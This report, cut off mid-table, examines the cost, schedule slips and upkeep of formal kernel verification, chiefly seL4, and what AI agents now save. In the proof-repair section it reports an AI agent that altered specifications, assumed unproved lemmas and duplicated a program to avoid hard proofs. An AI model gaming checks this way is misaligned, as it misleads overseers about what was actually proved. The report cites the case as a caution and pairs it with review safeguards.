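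Ford Aerospace's *KSOS Final Report* (1981) also describes a "provably secure" replacement for Unix that the company designed using PSOS's method. A buyer who sees this phrase in a proposal should ask which theorems the team has proved, and about which code.

Two later European projects, VFiasco and Robin, tried to verify kernels written in C++. They produced a precise model of much of the language, but Klein and colleagues say the projects didn't verify substantial parts of a kernel. One of Robin's final products, *Nova Micro-Hypervisor Verification*, covers a single module of the source code.

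### Verisoft XT kept to its dates and dropped its goal

The German government funded Verisoft to verify a complete computer system, from the processor up to the applications. According to DFKI, a German AI research centre, the project was planned to last eight years, and the government had approved the first four, from July 2003 to June 2007. A year after that period ended, the researchers had spent about 30 person-years on the public part and had machine-checked about three-quarters of its proofs, but they never completed all of them.

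The next stage, Verisoft XT, was a three-year project, according to the University of Freiburg's *Verisoft XT*. Its main target was Hyper-V, Microsoft's commercial hypervisor. Reid's *Verifying the Microsoft Hyper-V hypervisor with VCC* puts Hyper-V at 100,000 lines of C and 5,000 of assembly, more than ten times the size of seL4, and notes that it was not written with verification in mind.

*Theory of Multi Core Hypervisor Verification*, by Cohen, Paul and Schmaltz (two from Saarland University and one from Microsoft), reports that by 2010 the researchers had verified "crucial and tricky portions" of the code with VCC, a solver-based tool for C. But they were still far from a theory, even on paper, of why those results would make the running system correct.

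One gap was circular reasoning. A C program needs a working call stack (the memory that tracks unfinished function calls), and its variables must stay where the compiler put them. A hypervisor sets up its own stacks and memory tables, mostly in C. A proof that relies on the ordinary rules of C therefore assumes part of what it is meant to prove, which is that the hypervisor sets these up correctly. The processor was another difficulty. Project members wrote a 300-page formal model of it, but the manufacturers' manuals left out details that a hypervisor depends on.

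Cohen and colleagues say they started with ideas for closing these gaps but hadn't worked out the details. Schmaltz (2012) praises the code verification but confirms that the project didn't establish a sound theory to support it. Eight years after the project ended, Baumann (2018), in *Verisoft XT Semantics Stack*, still named the missing semantics as the main issue. Klein and colleagues write that the project abandoned the Hyper-V proof and demonstrated some of the techniques on a small, idealised "baby hypervisor".

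Judged by its dates alone, Verisoft XT was on time. A fixed-term grant limits how late a project can be, so unexpected difficulty tends to reduce what the team delivers. A fair comparison of plan and outcome has to compare the theorem the team promised with what it proved.

seL4's builders had tested their method in advance. Tuch and colleagues called the full verification "a high-risk project", which is why their L4 pilot covered every stage from specification to verified code. A similar pilot on Hyper-V, followed all the way down to the processor, would probably have exposed the missing theory before anyone promised the whole proof.

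### What happened to seL4's forecasts

seL4's later proofs provide the best public record of slipped dates, because several of them had published forecasts. The original proof was late too. In about May 2008 the team expected to finish by the end of the year. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the last "sorry", Isabelle's marker for a theorem that someone has assumed but not yet proved, disappeared on 29 July 2009. The remaining work took about twice as long as forecast.

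The effort for the first refinement also grew. In 2008 the team described it as complete and put it at five person-years, but the final figure was eight. New kernel features may explain much of the difference, since Klein and colleagues estimate that re-verifying one group of them took 1.5 to 2 person-years.

The longest delay concerns the version of seL4 for mixed-criticality systems (MCS), in which vital and less important programs share a processor. If one chip controls a car's brakes and its music player, for example, the kernel must stop the music player from using processor time that the brakes need. Heiser, Klein and Andronick (2020), in *seL4 in Australia*, expected to finish verifying this version in early 2020. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Project Roadmap* later listed the proof as deferred to the last quarter of 2020, with a warning that all dates were indicative.

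In March 2026 the seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* forecast that the functional correctness proof for RISC-V processors would be complete in the third quarter of 2027. Before the end of July 2026 the Foundation announced that Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification, had completed it. Proofcraft finished more than six years after the first forecast date and at least eleven months before the last one.

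### Money or difficulty?

A lack of funding explains much of the delay between 2021 and 2024. Heiser wrote in a comment under his microkerneldude blog post *seL4 on RISC-V verified to binary code* (2021) that the MCS verification was under way but not fully funded. *seL4 verification roadmap* (Kolanski, Andronick and Klein, 2022) reports that there was money to start the proof about the C code but not to finish it. The seL4 Foundation's *Progress on MCS verification thanks to XCalibyte donation* reports that a donation from the company XCalibyte then paid for a framework of theorems covering the kernel's roughly 500 C functions. The Foundation kept seeking more funding, and by 2024 DARPA was supporting the work through PROVERS.

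But the proof was also much harder than the first forecast implied. Two years after the team had expected to finish, it was only starting on the C code. More money in 2020 would hardly have let it finish the remaining work within months.

McInerney (2024) explains the difficulty in *seL4 verification*. The MCS version has about 15% more code. If effort grew in proportion to code size, verifying the addition would take about 1.7 person-years on top of the 11 for seL4's refinement proofs. If effort grew quadratically, it would take about 3.5. Both figures are probably too low, because the new code also affects invariants that the team had already proved for the rest of the kernel.

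One of McInerney's examples is a loop. The kernel gives each program a budget of processor time, divided into portions that become available at different moments. The portion at the head of the queue must be at least twice as long as a fixed worst-case execution time. If it is too short, the loop merges it with the next portion until it is long enough. To show that the loop always stops, the team has to know that the whole budget is large enough, which requires a new invariant across the entire system. The team also has to prove that the circular array storing the portions in the C code always matches the list in the specification.

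The delay created more work. Kolanski and colleagues point out that the team had to maintain proofs for both versions of the kernel. Every code change meant repairing the proofs for all verified configurations, and improvements to the proof framework for one version didn't easily carry over to the other.

No one has published the hours spent on the MCS proof, so the share of the six years due to each cause is unknown. The most likely explanation is that the proof needed more labour than the available money could buy, and the search for funding then prolonged the work. For an estimator, this is strong evidence that dates can slip by years, but not of a particular overspend.

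### Did AI tools bring the MCS proof in early?

Nothing public supports that explanation. The announcement describes "considerable effort" and doesn't mention AI tools. The same news page includes thanks to Anthropic for reporting problems in seL4, but those problems were in code that the proofs don't cover.

The proof may not have been early. The March 2026 roadmap gives a single 2027 date for "C verification" and names no processor. After finishing the RISC-V proof, Proofcraft still had to adapt it to 64-bit Arm, and the 2027 date may include that work. This is more plausible than a sudden acceleration, because a team within about four months of finishing is unlikely to have forecast another sixteen for the same task. The roadmap entry may also have been out of date.

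The forecasts for 64-bit Arm without MCS were much more accurate. In 2022 the team had money only for the invariants, but by 2024 it had finished the functional correctness proof and expected to prove integrity by early 2025. The integrity proof was done by March 2026, though the roadmap doesn't give the month it was finished. The roadmap forecast the confidentiality proof for the second quarter of 2026, and Heiser (2026) forecast it for the middle of the year. The Foundation announced that proof shortly after 29 July.

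| seL4 proof | Forecast | Outcome | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original functional correctness | End of 2008 | July 2009 | About 7 months |
| RISC-V machine code | Early 2020, then third quarter of 2020 | Announced May 2021 | About a year from the first forecast |
| MCS functional correctness | Early 2020, then end of 2020, then third quarter of 2027 | Complete on RISC-V by July 2026; Arm still to come | More than 6 years from the first forecast |
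| 64-bit Arm integrity | First quarter of 2025 | Complete by March 2026 | Unknown |
| 64-bit Arm confidentiality | Second quarter of 2026 | Announced after 29 July 2026 | At least a month |

The team made the confidentiality forecast only a few months before the work ended, and had already proved the same property on another processor. The MCS forecast was for a new design with new invariants. A buyer should therefore trust a completion date more when the team has already finished a very similar project.

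### Borrowing a distribution from other software

Reference-class forecasting corrects overly optimistic estimates by using the record of similar finished projects. The estimator divides each project's actual cost by its estimated cost and ranks the ratios. If eight out of ten projects cost no more than 1.5 times their estimate, adding 50% to a new estimate should be enough about 80% of the time. The method draws on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that planners pay too much attention to the details of their own project and too little to how similar projects turned out.

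Verification has too few cases for this. The estimator needs projects with both an advance estimate and an actual figure. For effort, the only clear example here is seL4, whose 2005 forecast came close to the later rough estimate. The dates in the table above come from one kernel and largely the same people, so they aren't independent. Even five good cases could easily be misleading, because if one project in six ends in a severe overrun, there is a 40% chance that a sample of five contains none.

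The nearest large reference class is ordinary software and IT. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think*, examined 1,471 IT projects and found an average cost overrun of 27%. But one in six of the projects had an average cost overrun of 200% and a schedule overrun of almost 70%. If a sixth of the projects overran by 200%, the rest must have averaged about 8% under budget, so the extreme cases account for the whole average overrun. Adding 27% to every estimate would therefore give most projects more than they need and the worst ones far too little.

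Other surveys give similar averages. In a 2003 review, Moløkken and Jørgensen found that 60–80% of software projects overran in effort or time, by 30–40% on average. They contrasted this with the often-quoted average cost overrun of 89% reported by the Standish Group, a consultancy.

These figures are only a rough substitute. A company installing a payroll system knows that such systems exist, whereas the Verisoft XT team was trying to prove something nobody had proved before, which suggests that verification projects are more likely to fail. But an estimate based on a finished proof of a similar system already includes the work its team spent on unexpected problems, so it may need less correction than one built up from a list of tasks.

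### The ledgers that nobody published

With the partial exception of UCLA Secure Unix, the best records of effort come from projects that succeeded, because their builders had a result to publish and a reason to explain what it cost. This survivorship bias makes verification look cheaper and more reliable than it was for its funders.

Suppose a funder supports three similar projects and each spends 20 person-years. One finishes its proof and the other two are abandoned. The published cost of the proof is 20 person-years, but the funder has paid for 60. A company that plans a single project won't pay for the other two, but it runs the risk that its own project will be abandoned.

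The cases in this section can't show how often verification projects fail, because researchers chose to write about them, some date from a time when proof tools were primitive, and PSOS may never have aimed at a full proof. Unfinished projects can also produce work that later projects use. The seL4 team built its proofs about C on an environment developed in Verisoft, which didn't complete its own proofs, so Verisoft's costs include part of seL4's.

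### A rule for the contingency

A reasonable rule is to set three limits before work starts. The numbers come from IT projects and seL4, so they are a judgement, not a measured distribution for verification.

1. **Effort:** Authorise 1.4 times the estimate. That covers both the 27% average overrun among Flyvbjerg and Budzier's projects and the 30–40% that Moløkken and Jørgensen found typical.
2. **Goal:** Decide in advance what happens if the team reaches that limit. The funder can either be ready to pay up to three times the estimate, which matches the 200% overrun of the worst sixth of IT projects, or name a smaller theorem that it would accept.
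3. **Date:** Start the clock only when someone has committed money for the whole proof. Any outside commitment, such as a product launch, should still be possible if the work takes twice as long as planned.

For an estimate of 10 person-years over two and a half years, the funder would authorise 14 person-years. At $244,000 a person-year, the higher rate implied by the seL4 papers, that raises the budget from $2.4m to $3.4m. The funder would also have to choose between accepting a possible total of $7.3m and settling for a fallback theorem, and shouldn't promise customers the proof in less than five years. The funder would need a separate allowance for regulatory approval, since CompCert was not qualified until years after its proof existed.

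The contingency should apply to only one estimate. If the budget already uses the higher, quadratic estimate of how proof effort grows, multiplying it by three would count some of the same risk twice. A successful pilot that covers every stage justifies a smaller contingency, while a new processor model or an unfamiliar form of concurrency justifies a larger one.

### Signs that a proof is slipping

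Invariants added late are the clearest warning of an overrun, because each new one has to be proved to hold for every operation in the system. A project that is still adding them when it starts on the C code has probably underestimated the remaining work. The team should record how many invariants it adds each month and how many existing proofs each one breaks.

A manager can also count the remaining "sorry" markers, which the proof assistant makes easy to find. The count should fall over time, but it doesn't show how many hours of work remain, because one missing proof may take an afternoon and another may take months. If the count stays level while people keep finishing proofs, they are finding new things to prove as fast as they prove the old ones.

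What a team reports can also be a warning sign. UCLA's specification was nearly complete when most of the proofs were still missing, and Verisoft XT's researchers verified difficult code without a theory that connected it to the machine. A funder can guard against both problems by asking early for the exact final theorem, a list of its assumptions, and one small part of the system verified end to end. It should also check whether the interface is still changing and whether the money covers the whole proof or only its next stage.

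## The cost of keeping a proof up to date

A proof covers one version of the code and one model of the hardware. When either changes, someone has to check whether the proof still works and repair it if it doesn't. Upkeep therefore belongs in the budget as a yearly cost, and over a long service life the total can exceed the cost of the original proof.

### Why proofs break

The steps of a proof refer to exact definitions in the code and the specification. Suppose a programmer changes a telephone directory so that it stores first names and surnames separately. The list may still be sorted correctly, but every proof step that mentions the old combined name fails. Someone then has to work out whether the new code is wrong or only the proof needs updating.

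Klein and Kolanski (2021), in *Proof Robustness in the seL4® verification*, list other causes of proof maintenance. A team may reorganise a proof or add a property, and a new version of the proof assistant can break proofs about unchanged code. By 2021 the seL4 proofs had grown from 200,000 lines to a million, so the team had five times as much to maintain.

The seL4 team reruns its proofs automatically after each change, so finding the ones that broke takes little effort. Verified code also needs no fixes for implementation bugs, a common kind of maintenance, as Klein and colleagues point out. Code outside the proofs still needs such fixes, and the seL4 Foundation devoted much of a 2026 release, seL4 17.0.0, to them.

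### Four kinds of change

Klein and colleagues describe what several changes to seL4 cost:

| Kind of change | Example | Time to build | Effort to re-prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local optimisation | A small speed-up that leaves the kernel's behaviour the same | About 1 day | 2–3 days |
| Independent feature | A system call that combines a short sequence of existing calls | 1 day | Under a quarter of a person-month |
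| Large feature | Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years, or 32% of earlier proof effort |
| Change to a basic feature | Reply capabilities | Not given | About 1 person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort |

The team repeatedly made local optimisations, and the proof work was always small and roughly proportional to the size of the change. Each of the other rows describes a single case. Klein and colleagues say they can't quantify the cost of change in general.

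The 17% and 32% figures both seem to be shares of the work done by that stage of the project, not of the final 20.5 person-years. One person-year is 17% of about 5.9 person-years, and 1.5 to 2 person-years is 32% of about 4.7 to 6.3. Taking 17% of 20.5 would give 3.5 person-years, more than three times the one person-year that the change took.

### How a small change cost a person-year

Adding reply capabilities changed less than 5% of the kernel's code. A reply capability is a single-use permission to answer a message, which the kernel creates when the message arrives and deletes immediately after use.

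Creating or deleting a capability is safe only if many conditions hold, and the kernel had previously restricted both operations carefully. Now they could happen during ordinary messages, so the team had to prove the conditions on many new paths through the code. Where some of the conditions were false, the team had to write special-case proofs or change existing invariants, and then prove every changed invariant again for the whole kernel.

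Suppose a kernel has 50 operations and 40 invariants, which makes 2,000 cases to prove. A new ten-line operation that fits the existing invariants adds 40 cases. Another operation of the same length might also force the team to rewrite five invariants, which would reopen another 250 cases among the existing operations.

The large feature took much less work for its size. It modified 12% of the existing Haskell code and added another 37%, but needed only minor adjustments to the old invariants. However, it introduced many new invariants, which the team had to prove for every kernel call, old and new.

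Changes to a specification can also break existing proofs. Time protection is a set of kernel mechanisms that stop one program from learning about another by timing its own memory accesses. To verify it, researchers at UNSW Sydney first planned to make seL4's abstract specification track every memory address the kernel touches. Sison (2026), in *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*, counts more than 685 proof breakages from this change, excluding those the team had already fixed.

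The researchers then replaced the running record with an invariant requiring that references between kernel objects never point outside a fixed set of addresses. In an abstract for the 2026 seL4 summit, Sison reports that the change removed the main cause of the breakages, though the new proof is still in progress. Before committing to a design, a manager can look for such savings by making a trial edit, rerunning the proofs and counting the failures.

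### One kernel, many configurations

A kernel that runs on many boards has many versions to keep verified. In January 2020, Klein told the seL4 mailing list that adapting the proofs to a similar 32-bit Arm board would take between an hour and a few days, provided only a few hardware constants changed. *Reducing the reliance on verification experts for seL4 proofs* (Klein, 2023) gives a range of a few days to a few weeks for new platforms in general.

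Maintaining the proofs afterwards was the bigger problem, because each port added another copy to repair and recheck, and a single check took more than six hours.

Coverage has since improved a great deal, but the published counts don't form a consistent series:

| Published | Share verified |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 6 of 32 platforms (19%) |
| 2024 | 18 of 32 configurations (56%) |
| 2025 | 90% of Arm platforms, up from 13% "in the last year" |

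The 2024 count comes from McInerney, and the last row from Klein's abstract in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2025 Abstracts* (2025). Klein lists 22 Arm platforms and seven others. If McInerney was counting the same things, at least 11 of the 18 were Arm platforms, which is half of Klein's 22. That is far above Klein's starting point of 13%, so the starting point was probably earlier than the 2024 count, or the two used different definitions.

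A verified platform may also lack some proofs. In May 2026, the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* page described nine configurations. Only one, for the 32-bit Arm board Sabre Lite, had a proof reaching down to the machine code. The 64-bit Intel configuration had a proof of functional correctness but no security proofs. The Foundation has since announced further proofs for Arm and RISC-V, but a buyer still needs to check which properties have been proved for the exact board and options.

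### Repairing shared proofs once

The seL4 team first reduced the repeated work by splitting its proofs into a generic part, which covers subjects such as threads and messages, and a part for each processor architecture. *Architecture Split*, a project document, explains that copying everything and fixing the copy was a poor approach because so much of the material was similar.

The generic proofs rest on explicit assumptions about the processor, and each architecture has its own proofs that those assumptions hold, so engineers can repair a generic proof once for all architectures. *Adapting to demand* (Brecknell, 2020) reports that almost all the architecture-specific proofs concern virtual memory, which translates the addresses programs use into physical ones.

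The split saves human work but not all the computing, because the proof assistant still has to recheck the shared proofs for each architecture. In 2024, the team had split the proofs of the abstract invariants but was still working on the refinement proofs.

Klein's team is using a different solution for boards with the same architecture. The old proofs contained fixed values, such as the address where a board's memory begins. The team is replacing these with conditions, for example that the address must be a multiple of a certain number and above some limit. Once the team has proved the kernel correct for all values that meet the conditions, the build system can automatically check whether a new board's values meet them. By 2025, one new port had needed no work from proof engineers.

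This works well for numbers but less well for options that select different code. Ten independent on/off options give 1,024 combinations, and seL4 had more than 120 configuration options when the project began. In 2020 Brecknell listed mixed-criticality support and multiple cores as "impossible" to handle as simple configuration choices.

### The timing analysis that stopped working

Upkeep also includes the tools behind a guarantee. In 2011 researchers produced the first sound and complete worst-case timing analysis of a kernel that protects programs from one another. Such an analysis gives an upper limit on how long the kernel can take, which matters if a brake controller must respond within a millisecond. By 2014 the calculated limit on seL4's delay in handling an interrupt was 481 microseconds, compared with 95 observed in practice.

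The analysis relied on a heavily modified version of a tool called Chronos. *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had become unusable by about 2017. Chronos no longer had a maintainer, and the researchers lacked processor timing data they could trust. The kernel's correctness proofs remained in use, but nobody could reproduce the timing result for a current version.

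In July 2026 Sillitoe and colleagues presented a revived analysis for 64-bit RISC-V. They chose another open-source tool, Heptane, partly because they could maintain and extend it themselves. Heptane was designed for ordinary applications, so they had to add support for kernel features such as switching to a user program instead of returning from a main function.

The analysis then failed to finish. It examined each block of code separately for every sequence of calls that could reach it, which turned about 3,200 blocks into 1.5 million. Processing them in a better order made the previously infeasible analysis of the processor's caches finish in about an hour.

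The first complete run gave a worst case of about 21 million processor cycles. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the team used placeholder instruction timings and the same limit for every loop. seL4 went roughly nine years without a usable analysis and still has no timing guarantee for this version. The talk doesn't report how much effort the revival took, so it can't be used to estimate the cost of reviving neglected tools. The long gap is still a good reason to fund tool maintenance while people who understand the tools are available.

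### Can AI agents do the repairs?

Proof repair looks well suited to AI agents. They can work from the old proof, the checker shows them where it fails, and many repairs are repetitive. In 2021 Klein and Kolanski wrote that work on automatic repair had begun but much remained to be done.

*Are we formal proofs yet?* (Spiwack, 2026) describes a more recent, small experiment. Spiwack, an engineer with a doctorate in the field, had an AI agent write and prove a small SAT solver in Rocq. When the code changed, the agent was "rather effective" at updating the proofs. It often detected that a proof needed a new lemma in another file and added it, which conventional automation doesn't do.

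The agent also avoided difficult proofs by altering specifications and assuming lemmas that it should have proved. Once, it duplicated the whole program to avoid proving that a reorganised version was correct. Spiwack therefore recommends keeping the important statements separate from the proofs, so that a reviewer can easily see any change to those statements.

Spiwack usually used up a week's computing allowance in under two days, and guessed that writing and repairing proofs together took about a hundred times as much computing as code. The experiment also left a proof file of more than 7,000 lines that Spiwack didn't understand, which made it hard to see why some repairs were slow.

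Spiwack also cites a larger case, Nik Swamy's account of moving a verified garbage collector (a program that frees unused memory) to a new version of the proof language F*. The work still took a lot of labour, but considerably less than a manual port would have. Neither account measures the hours or cost per repair, so they support trying agents on upkeep but not budgeting for a particular saving. A team could measure the saving by having agents update the proofs for some past code changes, then comparing the total cost, including human review, with the cost of the hours engineers originally spent.

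### A formula for yearly upkeep

An estimator can multiply the number of changes of each kind by the effort to re-prove one, then allow for extra configurations and fixed work:

**Yearly upkeep = R × [1 + s × (m − 1)] + F**

- R is the repair effort for one configuration: the sum, over all kinds of change, of changes per year × person-years per change.
- m is the number of configurations the team keeps verified.
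- s is the share of each repair that the team has to repeat for every additional configuration.
- F is fixed yearly work, such as updating the proof assistant and maintaining other tools.

The example below uses the seL4 figures for effort per change, with 220 working days in a year. The other inputs are invented: the rates of change, three configurations, 30% of each repair repeated, and half a person-year of fixed work.

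| | Person-years per change | Stable kernel: changes a year | Stable kernel: person-years | Weekly changes: changes a year | Weekly changes: person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local optimisation | 0.01 | 6 | 0.06 | 40 | 0.40 |
| Independent feature | 0.02 | 2 | 0.04 | 10 | 0.20 |
| Change to a basic feature | 1 | 1 every 5 years | 0.20 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Large feature | 1.75 | 1 every 10 years | 0.18 | 1 | 1.75 |
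| **R: one configuration** | | | **0.48** | | **3.35** |
| Three configurations (R × 1.6) | | | 0.76 | | 5.36 |
| Fixed work | | | 0.50 | | 0.50 |
| **Yearly upkeep** | | | **1.3** | | **5.9** |

At $244,000 a person-year, proof upkeep costs about $0.3m a year for the stable kernel and about $1.4m for the fast-changing software. Over ten years, the stable kernel would need about 13 person-years of upkeep, more than the 11 that seL4's refinement proofs took. The fast-changing software would reach 11 person-years in about two years.

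Upkeep depends more on the kind of change than on the number of changes. If all 52 weekly changes were local optimisations, upkeep would be only 1.3 person-years, the same as for the stable kernel. Most of the 5.9 person-years comes from the two changes that affect invariants throughout the system. Postponing one change to a basic feature would save 1.6 person-years, so programmers should discuss such changes with the proof team before writing the code.

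A company that releases weekly won't finish a proof repair that takes a person-year before the next release, so it has to delay the feature or ship a version without a complete proof. seL4's developers also let their verified version fall behind. In 2014 it took 227 processor cycles to send a message, compared with 188 for their fastest unverified version, and they didn't consider every small gain worth re-verifying. A maintenance contract should therefore state how far the verified version may fall behind the one customers use.

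These figures come from a kernel of under ten thousand lines, and changing an invariant in a larger system could take much more effort. The 2014 effort record leaves out general upkeep, so it can't be used to check the totals. A team should log its repair hours by kind of change from the start and replace the seL4 figures with its own after the first year. If its records show that AI agents halve the repair effort, the weekly case falls from 5.9 to 3.2 person-years, plus the cost of computing and any supervision not already counted.

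## How much proof labour AI now saves

The unit costs from seL4 and CompCert come from proofs that people wrote. AI agents can now write many such proofs, so an estimator has to decide how far to cut the old figures. Published results vary widely. One expert thought an agent had slowed the work down, while another reported spending a twentieth to a fortieth of the hours a person would need by hand. Much of the difference comes from what they were proving, when they tried it and how they measured the effect.

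### The claim that costs will collapse

In December 2025 Kleppmann calculated that seL4's proof had taken half a person-day for each line of code. He guessed that only a few hundred people in the world could write such proofs. For most software, he argued, the proof would cost more than the bugs it prevents. He expected AI to change that for three reasons:

1. Language models can write proofs. They still needed a specialist to guide them, but he thought full automation was plausible within a few years.
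2. A checker rejects invalid proofs, so it doesn't matter if a model is often wrong.
3. Writing a specification is much easier and quicker than writing the proof by hand.

If he is right on all three, computing can replace most of the specialist labour. A failed attempt then costs only tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies charge for. Some specialists think this has already happened. *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, a guide from the group behind the proof language F*, says the promise of AI automation for proofs "has largely become a reality" since late 2025.

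Heiser was far more doubtful in April 2025. Besides dismissing solvers for anything as complex as seL4, he wrote in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* that he didn't expect anyone to verify a system truly like it at significantly lower cost any time soon. A much cheaper proof of a comparable kernel, by any method, would count against that prediction.

Kleppmann is mostly right about checkers, but a buyer has to know what the checker accepted. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that let Lean accept a tiny false proof of the theorem. In one odd case, a text-handling function returned an empty string according to its logical definition, but the compiled version returned the whole string. A contradiction like that can be used to prove any statement. Lean's core checker was sound, but the false proof used an option that also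 trusts compiled code, as Lean's list of the proof's axioms showed. Lean's developers fixed the bug within five days, but buyers should still ask for the list of axioms with any proof they accept.

### Tests on theorems that people had already proved

A simple way to test a model is to take a theorem from a finished project, hide its proof and ask for a new one. Two research groups did this with seL4.

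In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) built Stepwise, a system that uses a small language model trained on about 26,000 seL4 theorems. The model proposes many possible next steps, and Isabelle tries them. Other tools repair faulty steps and discard dead ends. If the search stalls, Isabelle's automatic prover, Sledgehammer, tries to complete the proof. Stepwise proved 77.6% of the theorems held out of training, compared with 40.3% for Sledgehammer alone. It proved about 70% of theorems from parts of seL4 that the training had left out entirely.

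*Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a model called AutoReal on 660 theorems from files that seL4's developers mark as important. AutoReal writes a complete proof without feedback from Isabelle along the way. It proved 51.67% of the theorems. The best earlier result was 27.06%, on a different set of 340 seL4 theorems. Stepwise scored higher than AutoReal, but it was tested on different theorems and had far more chances to correct itself, so its score doesn't show that it is the better system.

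Both scores count theorems, and many of seL4's theorems have very short proofs. The theorems that Stepwise proved account for only 36.2% of the lines of proof in the test. It proved about 20% of the 393 theorems whose original proofs were longer than ten lines.

He and colleagues also report that Stepwise reduces human effort by 79.8%, but no human took part in that experiment. They gave the system the first few lines of the existing proof, then a few more, until it could finish. If it needed 30% of the lines, they counted a saving of 70%. They weighted all theorems equally, so a one-line proof counted as much as a hundred-line one. Nearly all of the 79.8% comes from the 77.6% of theorems that Stepwise proved without any help, so the figure mostly reflects the success rate.

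### Why a success rate is not a saving

The models in these tests started from a great deal of human work. One of AutoReal's theorems is that every capability a certain search function returns has a matching entry in the kernel's tables. AutoReal received the theorem, the function's definition and a lemma about working through a list. Someone had already realised that the lemma would help, stated it correctly and proved it.

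A finished project also contains only true theorems. The seL4 team had to discover what its invariants should be, and invariants took most of the effort in the first refinement.

Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an engineer's account of a trial in 2025, divides the work of a proof project into five tasks:

- deciding which concepts and theorems the project needs
- expressing them in the proof assistant
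- breaking large theorems into lemmas
- proving the lemmas
- finding out why something failed

The seL4 tests cover only the proving of lemmas that have already been stated. If that work takes 40% of a project's effort and a model does three-quarters of it, the project saves 30% of its effort, much less than the model's success rate might suggest.

The tests may also understate what AI can do now. Stepwise and AutoReal use small models that can't redesign a lemma or search a project for ideas. He et al. tried two larger models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, on a short seL4 proof, and both failed. But each had only about a minute to think, plus several chances to respond to error messages. An agent can read the project's files, run the proof assistant and keep going for hours. The best evidence about labour therefore comes from people who used agents on their own projects.

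### Three trials on real projects

An engineer at Galois asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to formalise a 2009 paper about concurrent programs. Halfway through the plan, the agent had produced 2,535 lines of Lean, about half of them proof. It could handle all five tasks with guidance, but the engineer thought the project had probably taken longer than it would have by hand. Rare conceptual mistakes caused most of the problems, because the agent wrote its misunderstandings into comments and later relied on them.

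Category Labs, which develops software for the Monad blockchain, reports a more favourable case. In July 2025 its team spent 4 person-weeks proving by hand, for a model of the design, that any transaction the network accepts can pay its fee. The team now thinks agents could do more than 95% of that work, cutting the time to less than one person-week. Nobody has repeated the proof with agents, so the fourfold saving compares a recorded time with a guess. Some evidence supports the guess. In January 2026 an agent adapted the model to a new design and proved the property again almost automatically.

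Guesses like this need some caution. The Galois engineer mentions a trial by METR, a research group that tests AI systems, in which software developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

Category Labs also found that agents often take days over a proof, and sometimes spend them trying to prove a false statement. When asked for a counterexample instead, the same agents tend to find one immediately, so it makes sense to ask for one before paying for a long proof attempt.

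Fiducia's *I Spent $3,000 on Claude Trying to Prove a Theorem* describes a proof about how the Rust language lends access to memory. Claude handled most cases easily, then got stuck on one. After four days, more than 3,000 attempts to compile and about $3,000, five lemmas remained unproved. A student then finished the proof in two days, using some of Claude's definitions and lemmas and its notes on what had failed. The two days therefore don't measure how long the whole proof would have taken by hand.

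The researcher estimated that Claude solved 80% of the proof obligations quickly, while the other 20% used 95% of the budget. At that ratio, a project with 100 obligations and a $3,000 budget would spend less than $2 on each easy one and more than $140 on each hard one. A pilot that includes only easy lemmas could therefore make the cost estimate far too low. The researcher advises stopping if the agent has made no progress after a day and $500.

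### Twenty to forty times less supervision

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports the largest saving for which hours were recorded. Philipp, who works for the German company secunet, supervised AI agents as they wrote and verified a collection of security software in SPARK. The agents wrote nearly all of its roughly 78,000 lines, and the SPARK prover discharged 49,280 proof obligations.

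Most of these obligations are much smaller than a theorem about seL4. One might be to prove that an array index is within bounds, another that a sum doesn't overflow. Philipp's agents proved functional correctness for a few components, including hash functions, AES encryption and a key-exchange method. For every communication protocol and every scheme meant to resist quantum computers, they proved only the absence of run-time errors. Code proved free of these errors won't read outside an array or use uninitialised memory, but it may still compute the wrong answer.

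Testing found mistakes in some of the code that AI agents wrote. In the software for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, an agent swapped two inputs when deriving encryption keys. The code passed every proof, but the first encrypted message failed when Philipp tested it against OpenSSH, a widely used implementation. For FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme, an agent wrote a routine that was correct only for the smallest version. Standard test data for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

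The saving of 20 to 40 times comes from FrodoKEM alone. A junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 hours, to write a comparable implementation and prove it free of run-time errors. Philipp supervised the agent for about six hours, which gives a ratio of 40. Including the time spent on review and on writing reusable instructions for the agent lowers the ratio to about 20. Philipp calls the comparison "illustrative only", and an experienced developer would probably have needed less than six weeks.

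FrodoKEM, the SSH software and another encryption scheme together took about 16 hours of human supervision and €150 in AI charges. At $244,000 a person-year, those 16 hours cost about $2,200, so for properties this simple, supervision still costs much more than the AI.

### A Unix-like kernel in 102 days

The best evidence about a whole system comes from Kaashoek and Zeldovich's *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026). They used Claude agents to verify xv6, a teaching operating system with 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. It supports files, processes and several processor cores, and its developers hadn't designed it for verification. The project took 102 days, including building a new proof framework on top of existing tools. The agents wrote about 1.27 million lines of Rocq, and the work exposed 11 bugs in xv6.

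The proof starts from the bytes of the compiled kernel and a detailed model of a RISC-V processor, so nobody has to trust the compiler. One theorem specifies what may appear on the screen when a user types certain commands. For example, if the user enters `echo hello world`, the system may print only `hello world` or one of a few listed errors.

This goes further than the original seL4 proof in some respects, covering several cores running at once, interrupts at any moment, the start-up code and power failures. But it doesn't prove that the system will ever respond, or that one process can't obtain another's secret data. seL4's builders later proved confidentiality for their system.

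Kaashoek and Zeldovich didn't publish their hours, but the dates give an upper limit. If both worked on all 102 days, they spent 204 person-days, or about 0.9 person-years at 220 working days a year. How large a saving that represents depends on the project chosen for comparison:

| Kernel | Person-years | Person-years per thousand lines | Ratio to xv6 |
|---|---|---|---|
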